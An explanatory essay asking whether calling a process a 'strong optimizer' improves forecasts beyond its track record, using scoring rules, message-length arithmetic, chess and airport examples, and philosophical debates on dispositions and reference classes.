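# Does "optimization power" predict anything that a track record does not, and how has it been measured?

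## What the question asks

Optimization power is how strongly a process tends to bring about outcomes that rank high by some goal. A chess player who nearly always wins has a lot of optimization power at chess. The term has been used since 2008, mostly by people who write about the future of artificial intelligence. They forecast that a process with a lot of optimization power will achieve its goal, even in situations where nobody has watched it work. Critics answer that the process's past results already support any forecast worth making.

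In a comment on Pradeep_Kumar's essay *Adjectives from the Future* (2019), a reader imagined a black box that produces an efficient, well-designed aeroplane when someone puts in the word "aeroplane", and an equally good wind turbine when someone puts in "wind turbine". The reader thought the box would also produce a good car if someone put in "car", and Kumar replied that the two earlier successes were reason enough to think so. The disagreement is over whether someone who calls the box "a powerful optimizer" can predict the car any better than someone who has only seen the aeroplane and the turbine.

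### The vocabulary

The terms come from a series of blog posts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published in 2008. Yudkowsky wanted one expression that would cover both minds and natural selection. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) he recalls that in 2002 he still thought of the two as a pair of opposites, one with foresight and one without. What broke up the pair, by his account, was a plot device in a science-fiction story he never finished: a physical effect that neither thinks nor evolves, yet narrows down what can happen. With three cases in hand instead of two, he looked for what they had in common. (He adds that he is no longer sure of the order of events, or even of the years.)

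An *optimization process* is anything that tends to bring about outcomes that rank high in some ordering. Engineers and natural selection are both examples. Yudkowsky preferred "process" to "optimizer" partly because the optimizing is often not done by a single agent. In a reply to a commenter on his post *Optimization* (2008), he gave the example of a nuclear power plant, which takes an economy and a history of science to produce, as well as a crew of people.

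A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worst to best without specifying how much better one is than another. In chess, the order is loss, draw, win. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. If the parts of its air conditioner were shuffled at random, nearly every result would still be recognizably a car, but one that its owner would rank below the original. For natural selection, the ranking is by success at leaving copies. The ranking can't be circular, because "higher" would then have no meaning. Circular rankings do occur in biology, where one variant of a gene can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can describe this cycle as optimization.

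The *baseline distribution* gives the probability each outcome would have if the process were absent or acted at random. A player who picks legal moves by rolling dice will almost never beat a grandmaster, so a win over a grandmaster is very improbable on that baseline. Yudkowsky uses improbabilities of this kind to measure optimization power in bits.

A *track record* is a process's observed past results, together with the conditions that produced them. The commenter whom Yudkowsky answered with the power plant example had said that he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island he would be lucky to build anything better than a litter. Someone who knew what he had built, but not where, would predict his next effort badly.

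Last, a *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the current one. In the black box example, the forecast for the car depends on which class the forecaster chooses. Aeroplanes and wind turbines both rely on surfaces shaped to turn moving air into force, so a forecaster who classes the two successes as "aerodynamic machines" will be less confident about the car than one who classes them as "machines" in general. The two successes alone do not show which class is right.

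### The two-forecaster test

Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Sam, are given the same track record of a process and use the same statistical model, but Sam also learns that someone has called the process a strong optimizer. Both then give probabilities for results nobody has seen yet. The label has predictive content beyond the track record if Sam's forecasts turn out better than Ruth's, and none if they don't.

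Before the test starts, Ruth and Sam have to attach a goal to the label by agreeing on a preference ordering. The economist Robin Hanson, in the first comment under *Optimization*, pointed out that any behaviour can pass for the optimization of something unless there is some prior restriction on what a process might prefer, though he added that this seems to cause little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky answered that beliefs about a system's preferences are worth having only when they yield advance predictions, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. Agreeing on an ordering is fairly easy for the black box, since the input word fixes most of it, but Ruth and Sam would still need to settle what counts as a good car.

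They also need a way to say whose forecasts were better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe the standard method. Each forecaster receives a penalty that depends on the probabilities stated and on what then happened, and the one with the lower average penalty over many cases is the better forecaster. Under the *logarithmic score*, the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits. It is zero if the forecaster gave that outcome probability 1, one bit if 1/2, and infinite if 0.

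A simple textbook model assumes that the box has a fixed but unknown success rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. After two successes in two attempts, the probability of a third is 3/4. Ruth lowers this to 0.6 for the car, because a car is somewhat different from an aeroplane. Sam would also have said 0.6, but he has heard the label, so he says 0.8.

| Forecaster | Probability of a good car | Penalty if the car is good | Penalty if the car is bad |
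|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (record only) | 0.6 | 0.74 bits | 1.32 bits |
| Sam (record and label) | 0.8 | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits |

If the car is good, Sam finishes ahead of Ruth by log₂(0.8/0.6), or about 0.42 bits. If it is bad, he falls behind by log₂(0.4/0.2), or one bit. His extra confidence therefore helps him only if more than about 71% of such cases turn out well. Over a hundred cases, he would finish about 13 bits ahead with 80 good results and about 15 bits behind with 60. The comparison needs many cases, and they should include processes labelled weak as well as strong. Otherwise Sam's advantage might come from plain optimism, which he could have had without any label.

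The logarithmic score is what statisticians call *proper*, meaning that a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by stating the probability he or she really believes. If Sam believes 0.8 and says so, his expected penalty is about 0.72 bits. Saying 0.95 instead raises it to about 0.92 bits. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so the choice of score needs a reason.

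The logarithmic score suits optimization power well. Roulston and Smith (2002) show in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory* that it measures how far a forecast allows someone to compress the data. An efficient code uses about −log₂ *p* bits for an outcome of probability *p*, so better forecasts mean shorter messages. Yudkowsky proposed this kind of test in *Optimization*. He wrote that a message describing what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what happens afterwards by more than the message's own length, and that otherwise there is "no predictive benefit" in viewing the system as an optimization process. Ruth and Sam can use the logarithmic score to calculate how much shorter the description becomes.

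Yudkowsky's version is stricter than theirs in one respect. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) requires the gain in accuracy to exceed the number of bits needed to state the added hypothesis, whereas Sam's gain is counted without subtracting the bits needed to state the label. Suppose "strong" and "not strong" were equally likely beforehand, so that stating the label takes one bit. A single good car gains Sam only 0.42 bits. When 80% of results are good, his average gain is 0.13 bits per case, so he needs eight cases to offset the label, and more if somebody must also tell him the goal.

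The same arithmetic gives a precise meaning to the suspicion that the label is empty. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on prediction markets, shows that under a logarithmic score the expected gain from learning a fact is proportional to the mutual information between the fact and the outcome, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Ruth and Sam already have the record, so the label helps them only if it adds information to the record. Suppose the label "strong" is given to any process with two successes in two attempts. Ruth could work out that label from the record, so it adds no information and cannot help a forecaster who already makes full use of the record. Real forecasters work with crude models, though, and a label that is redundant in principle might still improve their forecasts.

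### Where a label could help

Optimization power can add little to a prediction when the track record is long and the next case is like the earlier ones. If a chess player has won 900 of 1,000 games against a certain pool of opponents, the probability of winning the next game against that pool is close to 0.9, and calling the player a strong optimizer hardly changes that estimate. The concept is more likely to improve predictions about a new kind of task, results beyond the observed range, or a process with no record at all.

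The car is a new kind of task. Statistical guarantees about future performance normally assume that old and new cases are drawn independently from the same source. When they aren't, past success doesn't statistically guarantee future success, as Yudkowsky writes in *Magical Categories*, a post about training AI systems. Ruth can get a number for the car from her model only because she has assumed that cars belong in roughly the same class as aeroplanes and turbines. The label might give Sam a reason for that assumption, or it might only restate it, in which case it doesn't help him.

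A track record is also harder to use for predicting results beyond the observed range. Suppose a chess player has won all twenty of her games against club players. The textbook model gives her a 21/22 probability of winning her next game against a club player, but it is no use for predicting a game against a grandmaster. Either an ordinary master or a world champion could have won all twenty games, because the opponents were too weak for the difference to show. Knowing which she is would help Sam a lot. Whether he can learn this from someone calling her "strong" depends on how that person found out.

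When a process has no track record, such as a machine that nobody has switched on yet, Ruth has to rely on a broad reference class such as "new machines of this general type". The label can change Sam's forecast most in this case, but it is hard to check whether the change was in the right direction, because a process without a record is often one of a kind and a single score may only reflect luck.

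In all three places, people can easily credit the label with what comes from the knowledge of the person who applied it. In Kumar's example, people believe a doctor who calls some tablets "sleeping pills" more readily than a schoolboy who does, and they are right to, because the doctor knows that the tablets contain benzodiazepine, which usually works. A patient who hears "sleeping pills" from a doctor forecasts better afterwards because the doctor knows the ingredient, and a patient told about the benzodiazepine instead would have forecast just as well.

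Sam's label may likewise rest on results that Ruth hasn't seen. Suppose the person who told him "this box is a strong optimizer" had watched it turn out forty other machines, several with wheels and engines. Sam will beat Ruth because of those forty machines. A fair test of the label has to give Ruth everything the labeller saw, including any further results or facts about how the box works inside, and then check whether Sam still has an advantage. Kumar adds that a doctor's word is worth less for a brand-new formula, since the doctor has probably never seen what it does. Similarly, someone who calls an untried machine a strong optimizer has no results to go on and must be reasoning from the design, so Ruth should see the design too.

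## The case that calling something a strong optimizer supports predictions

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what he expects when he believes that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a better player than "Mr G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for the title. The belief doesn't lead him to expect different moves. His argument for the label "strong optimizer" depends on his being a weak player. Asked what either man would play in a given position, he could only name the best move he could find himself, so he would give the same answer for both.

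He answers that he expects different results. When the two men play each other, he thinks "Kasparov wins" is more likely than a draw or a win for Mr G, and the stronger he thinks Kasparov is, the higher the probability he gives it. If he gives Kasparov 60%, a draw 30% and Mr G 10%, and these are the true frequencies, his average penalty under the logarithmic score is about 1.30 bits a game. A spectator who has heard of neither man and gives each result one third has an average penalty of 1.58 bits. The belief that Kasparov is better therefore reduces the penalty for forecasting results by about 0.29 bits a game, but it doesn't help a weak player forecast moves.

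Yudkowsky imagined a chess machine that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's possible moves in the same position. If he thought Kasparov had a 10% chance of making a move, the machine would make it one time in ten. His forecast for the next move would therefore be the same for both players, but he would expect to beat the machine easily and lose badly to Kasparov. If the machine made a move he thought very unlikely, he would be pleased, because it had probably blundered, but if Kasparov made the same move, he would worry about what he had missed. *Expected Creative Surprises* calls this combination of unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes a "weird balance".

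The lottery's choices don't depend on merits that Yudkowsky can't see, so when it picks a move that looks bad to him, the move usually is bad. Kasparov makes a bad-looking move mostly when it is better than it looks. The belief that Kasparov is strong is a belief about how his choices depend on their consequences, and a weaker player's list of move probabilities doesn't include that dependence. Yudkowsky concedes that the effect relies on the observer's limits. Someone who could follow every line of play to its end, and assigned probabilities to whole games instead of single moves, would have no gap between predicting moves and predicting results. Nobody can do this calculation for chess, and the case for the label applies to forecasters in that position.

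### The drive to the airport

Yudkowsky's other main example involves no opponent. He is visiting an unfamiliar city, and a friend offers to drive him to the airport. Before he gets into the car, he is confident that they will arrive, although at each crossing he has no idea whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight. He would make the same prediction if the friend lived in another part of town and every turn were different.

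He contrasts this with more familiar ways of predicting. To predict where billiard balls will be after a shot, we normally have to work through the collisions in between. Some systems allow a shortcut. If a coin starts at heads and turns over once a minute, we can predict that it will show heads after 100 minutes without picturing each turn. But the same rule also predicts what it will show at minute 37. Yudkowsky's model of the drive predicts where the car will end up but not how it gets there, and it doesn't require the starting point.

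To make this forecast, Yudkowsky must also know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough. Without knowing the goal, he can't make the forecast, however capable the driver is. *Aiming at the Target* (2008) makes the same point about chess: if Yudkowsky knows that Kasparov is playing but not which colour Kasparov has, he can't say whether white or black will win. (Not knowing who will win is quite different from expecting a draw.) When the goal is known, the label supports a forecast even where success is unlikely. Yudkowsky expects a more intelligent player to lose to a much more powerful enemy too, but less badly than a less intelligent player would.

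In these examples the goal is known from the rules of chess or from the friend's offer. Elsewhere an observer has to infer it from behaviour. In a comment under *Optimization*, Yudkowsky argues that this is feasible because most things worth calling optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than anyone watches them, and because optimizers of one kind, such as human beings, tend to want similar things.

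The forecast also depends on knowing the limits of what the process can do. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), Yudkowsky considers a novice facing a top chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. "It will win" is a safe forecast partly because the novice knows the program's limits. An observer who doesn't know them can forecast much less, because somebody might unplug the program, and it couldn't stop them.

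### Why the starting point has to vary

Under *Optimization*, Yudkowsky told Shane Legg, who worked on formal definitions of machine intelligence, that he calls something an optimization process only if it reaches the same goal across different occasions, conditions and starting points. Otherwise, he said, one might as well leave out the goal and describe a single chain of causes, which would end up somewhere else if anything disturbed it.

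An exchange in the comments on *Aiming at the Target* shows the difference. Richard Kennaway, who had built a simulated walking robot, proposed giving a driver a list of turns without naming the destination, to see where the driver ends up. Nick Tarleton replied that such a driver isn't pursuing the destination, because a single closed street would be enough to stop the driver from getting there.

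Knowing that someone has a goal can support a forecast that past results alone do not. Suppose one driver follows a fixed list of turns to the airport, while another knows the city and wants to get there. When every street is open, both always arrive, so their track records are identical. If each of the ten streets on the route independently has a 5% chance of being closed on a given day, the driver with the list gets through with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, while the other goes around the closures and nearly always arrives. An observer could predict this difference by knowing which driver has the goal, but not from their arrivals on days when every street was open.

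However, the observer first has to learn which driver is which, by asking, looking for a list on the dashboard, or watching what happens when a street closes. Watching a closure adds to the track record, and asking or looking gives information that a fair test would also give Ruth, the forecaster who works without the label. Kennaway added that a driver who plans a route to the airport and then follows it blindly will fail just like the driver with the list. The arrival is predictable because the driver continually corrects course along the way, and planning is neither necessary nor enough for that.

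The same idea answers a broader complaint in *The Futility of Intelligence* (2012), where a writer using the name XiXiDu compares "intelligence" to "magic" and argues that saying a machine has an advantage because it is intelligent supports no new predictions. A commenter called Yvain disagreed. Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out a head start and lazy competitors, and saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent rules out superior numbers, better weapons and luck. Yvain was talking about explanation, but the distinction matters for forecasts too. If Lee won through superior numbers, he should start losing when the numbers even out, whereas skill should preserve more of his advantage. The label is useful because it identifies one possible cause of the record, and different causes carry over to different conditions. Whoever applies it still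 needs a reason for choosing that cause.

### What 100 games would cost to describe

Yudkowsky's test for whether positing a goal is justified is *minimum message length*, described earlier. The claim that there is a goal must save more bits than it takes to state.

If 100 games each end in a win or a loss, with even odds, reporting each result takes one bit, so the whole list takes 100 bits. If a player wins 95% of the games, and the sender and receiver both know this, a win takes only 0.07 bits to report and a loss takes 4.3. Since losses are rare, the list takes about 29 bits, which saves 71. The bits needed to state the claim about the player have to be subtracted from that saving. Stating whether the player is trying to win or to lose takes one bit, and choosing among twenty levels of strength, spaced 5% apart, takes another 4.3.

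| Share of games won | Bits to report 100 results | Saving against even odds | Saving after a 5.3-bit claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 99.3 | 0.7 | −4.6 |
| 75% | 81.1 | 18.9 | 13.6 |
| 95% | 28.6 | 71.4 | 66.0 |

For a player who wins 55% of games, the claim improves predictions too little to be worth adding unless there are more than 700 games to predict. This is a sensible result, since such a player is a very weak optimizer.

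But the 95% figure could come straight from a record of earlier games. A statistician who had never heard of goals could report "this side wins 95% of the time" and save just as many bits. So the calculation can distinguish a pattern from noise, but not a goal from a success rate. Yudkowsky saw this problem and added the condition in *Measuring Optimization Power* that there must be no better description that leaves out optimization. If a coin always comes up heads, he writes, nobody needs to say that it wants to, because "it always comes up heads" is enough. By that standard, we don't need to mention a goal to describe the 100 games either, if we treat them only as a string of wins and losses.

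Knowing the goal helps prediction more when the surface details of the results keep changing. Suppose Kasparov and his opponent draw lots for colours before each of 100 games, and a clerk reports which colour won. White wins about half the games, so a clerk who looks only at colours needs about 100 bits to record the results. Somebody who knows the draw, and knows that Kasparov is trying to win, expects Kasparov's colour to win and needs 29. Here the goal determines what to count. A statistician would soon think of counting Kasparov's wins too, and critics reply that from then on his record is enough to predict the results. But that count is easy to find in chess, where there are only two colours to try. When a driver has set off from a hundred addresses by a hundred routes, "reaches the airport" is a much shorter summary than any description of the turns, and it also applies to the next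 address.

According to Yudkowsky, calling something a strong optimizer helps with prediction when an observer can disturb the system in more ways than they can trace step by step, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. He describes this as a fact about the observer's knowledge. A sufficiently powerful mind might model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine, and would then not need to consider human goals to make its forecasts.

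### A machine with no known purpose

So far every forecast has begun with a known goal. In *Recognizing Intelligence* (2008) Yudkowsky asks what is left without one. He imagines landing on an alien planet and finding a gleaming machine. Large currents run through its cables, which turn out to be a flexible superconductor that works at high temperatures, and dozens of gears turn in perfect mesh. He has no idea what the machine is for, yet he is sure that something designed it. (He still uses the example: *Instrumental Convergence* (2025) opens on a distant planet with giant metal pipes and superconducting cables.)

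His explanation is that very different goals share many of the same subproblems. Hard metal keeps its shape, which helps with any purpose that lasts longer than a moment. Gears carry force from where it is generated to where it is used, and cables do the same for electricity. Most randomly chosen shapes would jam or fly apart if they turned against each other. An observer can see that the parts solve such problems well without knowing what goal they serve.

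The inference assumes that the makers' goals have some regularity. If visitors saw the aliens baking cheesecakes in many places and at many times, they would conclude that the aliens like cheesecake. If the visitors seriously allowed for goals that change at random from moment to moment, a heap of dust or a rainstorm would be as likely a product of design as the machine, and nothing would count as evidence.

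From this, the explorer can predict that the next panel probably hides more parts that fit together, such as cables that lead somewhere and gears that mesh. That prediction is informative because most arrangements of metal would prove it wrong. But some of what the explorer can predict doesn't depend on the machine having been designed. A superconducting cable will carry current with no resistance whoever made it, and an explorer who has already seen twenty well-fitted parts can use that record to predict the next one. The explorer also can't tell what the machine will produce or whether it is dangerous.

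Even the forecast about parts depends on a guess about function. One commenter pointed out that a bomb is a machine meant to fly apart, so praising gears for staying together assumes something about their purpose. Another noted that natural selection has also built meshing gears and electrical conductors, so good parts are evidence of optimization but not of intelligence. That distinction affects what to expect from the next machine. A reader of *Seq Rerun Recognizing Intelligence*, a later repost, suggested that creatures like bees might assemble the machines by instinct, in which case the machines should all look much alike. Makers who adapted each design to its site would presumably leave more variety. The word "optimized" fits both cases, so an explorer can't use it to choose between these forecasts.

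### Pinballs, coins and thermostats

Many of Yudkowsky's readers found the airport drive less remarkable than he did. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* called Nominull pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and asked, "Is gravity really such a genius?"

The pinball meets several of Yudkowsky's conditions. The final outcome is narrow, the steps are unpredictable, and the ball gets there from almost any starting point. But it can't get around an obstacle. If the hole is blocked, the ball comes to rest in some other low spot. As one commenter pointed out, water never climbs a small rise to reach a longer descent on the other side. Another reader argued that the forecast is really a step-by-step one, made too quickly to notice: from each point the ball tends to go down, until it reaches the hole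 and can go no lower. On either account, the slope of the table predicts where the ball will rest, and assuming the ball has a goal doesn't improve the prediction.

A third reply was that someone who knows the chance of a left or right bounce at each pin can work out where the pinball will go, whereas someone with a probability for each of Kasparov's moves can't predict the winner without knowing that he is trying to win. Like Yudkowsky's lottery machine argument, this holds only for the probabilities a weak player would assign. Someone with the true probability of every move in every position, and enough time, could compute Kasparov's results as mechanically as the pinball's.

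A reader later raised the coin objection, that no one can predict a single fair toss but anyone can predict that many tosses will come out close to half heads. Of all possible sequences of 1,000 tosses, about 99.9% contain between 450 and 550 heads, so the forecast is confident because it excludes almost none of them. One commenter had already made this point about gases and entropy, replying that to be 99.9999% sure of landing in a class that contains 99.9999% of the possibilities is to know nothing. Kasparov's wins and the arrival at the airport, by contrast, are outcomes that chance would rarely produce. A chess player who moves at random is a harder case, because the moves are unpredictable and yet the player will almost certainly lose to any competent opponent. But this forecast also follows from the player's lack of aim, together with the opponent's competence.

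Kennaway's thermostat is the hardest of these cases to dismiss. He wrote that if you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. He found neither this nor the airport example strange, because every control system produces steady results through varying actions, and this is how one can tell that a black box contains one. He also denied that prediction normally means running a model forward in time, since astronomers can find a planet's later position from a formula for its orbit. (The most precise planetary tables do come from step-by-step calculation, but the formula is enough for a single planet and the sun.) A reader called Patrick replied that Kennaway's argument supported Yudkowsky's point.

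Patrick was right about the thermostat but not about the planet. The orbital formula gives every intermediate position as well as the last without using a goal, as with the coin that turns over once a minute. The thermostat can be predicted from a goal. If someone turns the dial to 23°C, the forecast changes to 23 at once, even if the room has never been that warm. Similarly, if the friend hears that the flight has been cancelled and the visitor wants the railway station instead, the forecast changes to the station, even with no past trips there. The pinball and the tossed coin have no setting to change, so they can't be predicted this way.

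Still, nobody needs a general notion of optimization power to forecast a thermostat. On a very cold night the room will fall short of 23, and an engineer who knows the heater's output and the thickness of the walls can calculate by how much. Those facts determine how strongly the device can pursue its setting, and they are the kind of better description that Yudkowsky's extra condition refers to. Kasparov's goal is equally clear, but no one can work out his strength from how he is built, so an observer needs some other source to justify saying 95% rather than 55%.

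## The case that the label only restates the track record

The obvious basis for predicting that Kasparov will win is his past results. Richard Kennaway, who proposed the thermostat example, wrote in 2008 that people know almost nothing about how Kasparov wins at chess, but that there is nothing mysterious about this ignorance. Kasparov's record shows that he can beat all ordinary masters, and "knowing that he can, we can predict that he will". The forecast depends on Kasparov trying to win, but not on any notion of how powerfully he optimizes.

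In 2019 Pradeep_Kumar went further and objected to the term itself. *Adjectives from the Future* lists "optimization power" among names that describe a hoped-for result without giving the information a listener needs to judge whether it will happen.

### Names for results that haven't happened yet

Suppose a friend says he is on a weight-loss program. Most people would expect him to lose weight if he sticks to it, even though he hasn't said what it involves and it could be a diet of cheese pizza. If he had said that he runs for half an hour every day, they could have compared this with what running has done for other people. According to Kumar, "weight-loss" describes a future event, but listeners treat it as a feature they can already see. It's also hard to find fault with "a weight-loss program", whereas someone would correct him if he admitted to relying on a telemarketed ab machine.

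Kumar hypothesizes that people believe in a result more readily when they hear only an adjective describing it than when they can see part of how it would be achieved. The examples come from news reports and books. A "peace process" sounds likely to bring peace, while shaking hands and signing agreements in front of the world's press sounds less promising. "Rehabilitation" sounds more effective than thirty days without drugs, some lectures and a chance to talk. The "12-step program" has the same aim, but its name describes what people do in it and makes it sound like work.

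Kumar then considers a passage that describes a good car design as such a tiny target that only a powerful optimization process could hit it. He was inclined to agree, but then decided that this was "a null statement", because the only information it gives about the process is that its results will be optimized. If the claim had been that designing a car takes one teraflop of computing power, he would have immediately asked whether that was too little or too much.

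He is right that the passage is close to a definition. Yudkowsky measures optimization power by how improbable a result would be under the baseline, so a very improbable result indicates a lot of power by definition. But the disputed forecasts are that a process which has produced one good car will produce another, or a good boat, and those aren't true by definition.

*danger of suggestive terminology* quotes Drew McDermott's 1976 warning against giving parts of a program flattering names such as "understand" or "goal". He advised programmers to rename the part "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. The same test works on the black box that designs aeroplanes and wind turbines. Someone who is told only that the box is "a G0034" must judge it by the aeroplane and the turbine.

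Some of Kumar's readers thought he had misread the names. In their view, "weight-loss program" describes the program's aim, and everyone knows that it may fail. Kumar had suggested that people would ask better questions about the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets, if it were called "Mosquito Net Distributors". One of these readers replied that if nets stopped being the right method, the charity would keep its mission and switch to another method, such as "laser-guided toads".

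Kumar called this a good point. The charity is like the driver who goes around a closed street. Someone who knows its aim can predict that it will change its methods if nets stop working, which can't be predicted from a record consisting entirely of nets. However, knowing the aim doesn't help anyone predict how well the new method will work, which is what "power" is supposed to help predict.

### Experiments on names

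Kumar supports his hypothesis about credulity with examples and his own reactions to them, not with an experiment. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, tested a related idea. They asked 160 adults to read about someone who had behaved oddly. In one story, a man called Randy took an expensive painting from his office after a co-worker jokingly told him he should. Half the readers learned that Randy had a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. The other half learned that he had "Depathapy", a name the researchers had invented for the same tendency.

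Readers rated their satisfaction with the explanation at 4.40 on a seven-point scale when it included the name and 3.40 when it didn't. Readers who had seen the name also thought it more likely that another person with the same tendency would behave in the same way, with an average rating of 5.31 against 4.29 for the rest. But the name made no difference to what they expected of Randy five years later. In a third experiment, the researchers told both groups that the condition had caused the behaviour, and the gap in satisfaction shrank to about a third of a point. The researchers concluded that people take a name as a sign that some underlying cause exists.

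Technical terms have a similar effect. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants. One of their circular explanations was that candy gives off light when crushed because crushing candy can result in visible light. Readers found such explanations more satisfying when the researchers added jargon, such as a mention of colliding "charged leptons", and invented jargon also worked. Jargon didn't improve explanations that were already complete. Readers apparently noticed the gap in the circular ones and assumed that the unfamiliar words filled it. The effect shrank when they had to answer a follow-up question that required the missing content, which supports Kumar's advice to stop and ask for the features.

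Neither study tests Kumar's hypothesis directly. "Depathapy" doesn't describe a hoped-for result, and every reader saw a description of the behaviour, whereas the friend's listeners hear nothing about what he does. Cruz and Lombrozo measured satisfaction with explanations of things that had already happened, not belief in forecasts.

Even if Kumar is right about credulity, the label might carry some information and still do harm by persuading people too much. Suppose that 80% of a box's new designs turn out well. Ruth, who has only the record, gives each new design a 0.6 probability of turning out well. Sam, who also hears "strong optimizer", says 0.95. The label has moved Sam in the right direction, but his average penalty under the logarithmic score is 0.92 bits and Ruth's is 0.85. He would have scored better than Ruth if he had stopped at 0.8.

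### "Some model that fits"

Kumar made his other argument in the comments, replying to the reader who proposed the black box. The reader had also given the example of athletic fitness, where someone who hears about Bob's long jump will expect him to be good at lifting weights. Kumar replied that in all such examples the label is shorthand for a track record, since people call an athlete fit after seeing the results. Any forecast he made about the box would come from its record, "using some model that 'fits' that training data". He might predict a good car, but not necessarily a good film or a good laptop.

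Kumar preferred to use the Elo rating, a number calculated from a chess player's results against other rated players. A higher rating is already a reason to expect a player to beat a lower-rated one. It also leads people to ask sensible questions about which variant of chess the two will play, whom they have played before and how they have done recently. Kumar asked why anyone would add that a player has more "optimization power", a claim that "provokes fewer such questions".

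Each of those questions is about whether the next game resembles the games that produced the rating. Someone who earned a high rating in slow games may play less well in three-minute games. A listener who hears only "powerful optimizer" may not think to ask about the time limit.

### A power to cause sleep

Molière made a well-known version of Kumar's complaint in his 1673 comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*, in which performers act out a medical examination. The examiners ask the candidate why opium makes people sleep, and he replies that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to make the senses drowsy. They applaud and admit him to the profession. John Locke similarly objected in 1689 that talk of faculties amounted to saying "that digestion is performed by something that is able to digest".

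Elanor Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* sorts the objections philosophers have raised since then. Two of them form a dilemma. If opium's virtue is only that it reliably causes sleep, the candidate has repeated the question. If the virtue is something separate, he has introduced a mysterious entity that nobody can observe except through the sleep it is supposed to explain. The same dilemma applies to "strong optimizer". If it means only "gets good results", Ruth already has those results in the record. If it means something inside the process that produces them, whoever uses the label should be able to say what that is, or at least how they know it's there.

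Yet the candidate's answer has a little value. As Taylor points out, it directs attention to the opium instead of the sleepers or their surroundings. The patients might have fallen asleep because the room was dark, or because they expected to. If the cause lies in the opium, they should also fall asleep in a bright room when they don't know they have taken it. The candidate's answer would support that prediction even if every patient so far had knowingly taken opium in a dark room.

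Philosophers call properties of this kind *dispositions*. Fragility is the usual example, since a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. On one view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, having a disposition means having some underlying property that produces the behaviour in the right circumstances. That property may be an irregular atomic structure in one fragile object and weak bonds between molecules in another, and someone can call either object fragile without knowing which it has. David Lewis argued that if two things are exact duplicates on the inside and the same laws of nature govern both, they have the same dispositions. A new glass that exactly matches a fragile one is therefore fragile too, although it has no record of its own.

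Taylor discusses the example of a ten-ton sphere of uranium, which nobody has ever assembled. The philosopher Alexander Bird explains this by uranium's disposition to chain-react and explode before it reaches that weight. The prediction that nobody will ever assemble one is a very good one, at least for uranium rich enough in the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. But physicists base this prediction on measurements of how neutrons split atoms and how many escape from a lump of a given size. Without those measurements, knowing that uranium has a disposition to explode when there is too much of it wouldn't help anyone decide whether a kilogram was safe.

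Some dispositions also depend on the surroundings. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker considered a key that can open his front door. If he changes the lock, the key can no longer open the door, although the key itself hasn't changed. Its perfect record would then mislead anyone who didn't know about the new lock. The commenter's ability to build things also depends partly on the surroundings, since they could build far more in a workshop than on a desert island. If a process depends on its surroundings as heavily as the key does, calling it a powerful optimizer will mislead people as soon as those surroundings change.

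So the label can add something to a list of results if it means that something inside the process produced them and will produce more like them elsewhere. But Ruth can consider that possibility without hearing the word "optimizer". She can build one model in which a single hidden cause explains all the box's successes, and another in which each success has its own cause. She has trouble choosing between them because both fit the record.

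### Which future cases the record covers

Kumar's forecast runs into this difficulty. The box's two successes alone give no reason to separate a car from a laptop. Kumar presumably separates them because he knows that cars have more in common with aeroplanes than laptops do, which is not part of the record. The phrase "some model that fits" covers both the evidence and this extra knowledge, and much of the forecast depends on the extra knowledge.

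Philosophers call one form of this difficulty the *reference class problem*. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people attended, but only ten paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred, who attended, is both a Canadian and a former scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% if we class him with everyone who attended, 33% with the Canadians and 10% with the scouts. The narrowest class, Canadian scouts, gives no usable estimate because Alfred is its only member.

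(Taken literally, these numbers give Alfred away. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in all, so at least one of them was both, and that can only be Alfred. If eleven people paid, the puzzle works.)

Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the reference class problem affects every account of probability informative enough to guide reasoning, not only the one that equates probabilities with frequencies. He suggested treating all probabilities as conditional. "The chance that Alfred failed to pay, given that he is a scout" then has a definite value, and so does the chance given that he is Canadian. Hájek conceded that this doesn't settle which chance a person should rely on. Statistical software doesn't settle it either because, as Roth and Tolbert explain, fitting a model to data amounts to finding such groupings automatically.

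The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a more radical version in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he coined the word "grue". Here, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so the rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the record equally well. But for an emerald first dug up in 2101, the first rule predicts green and the second predicts blue.

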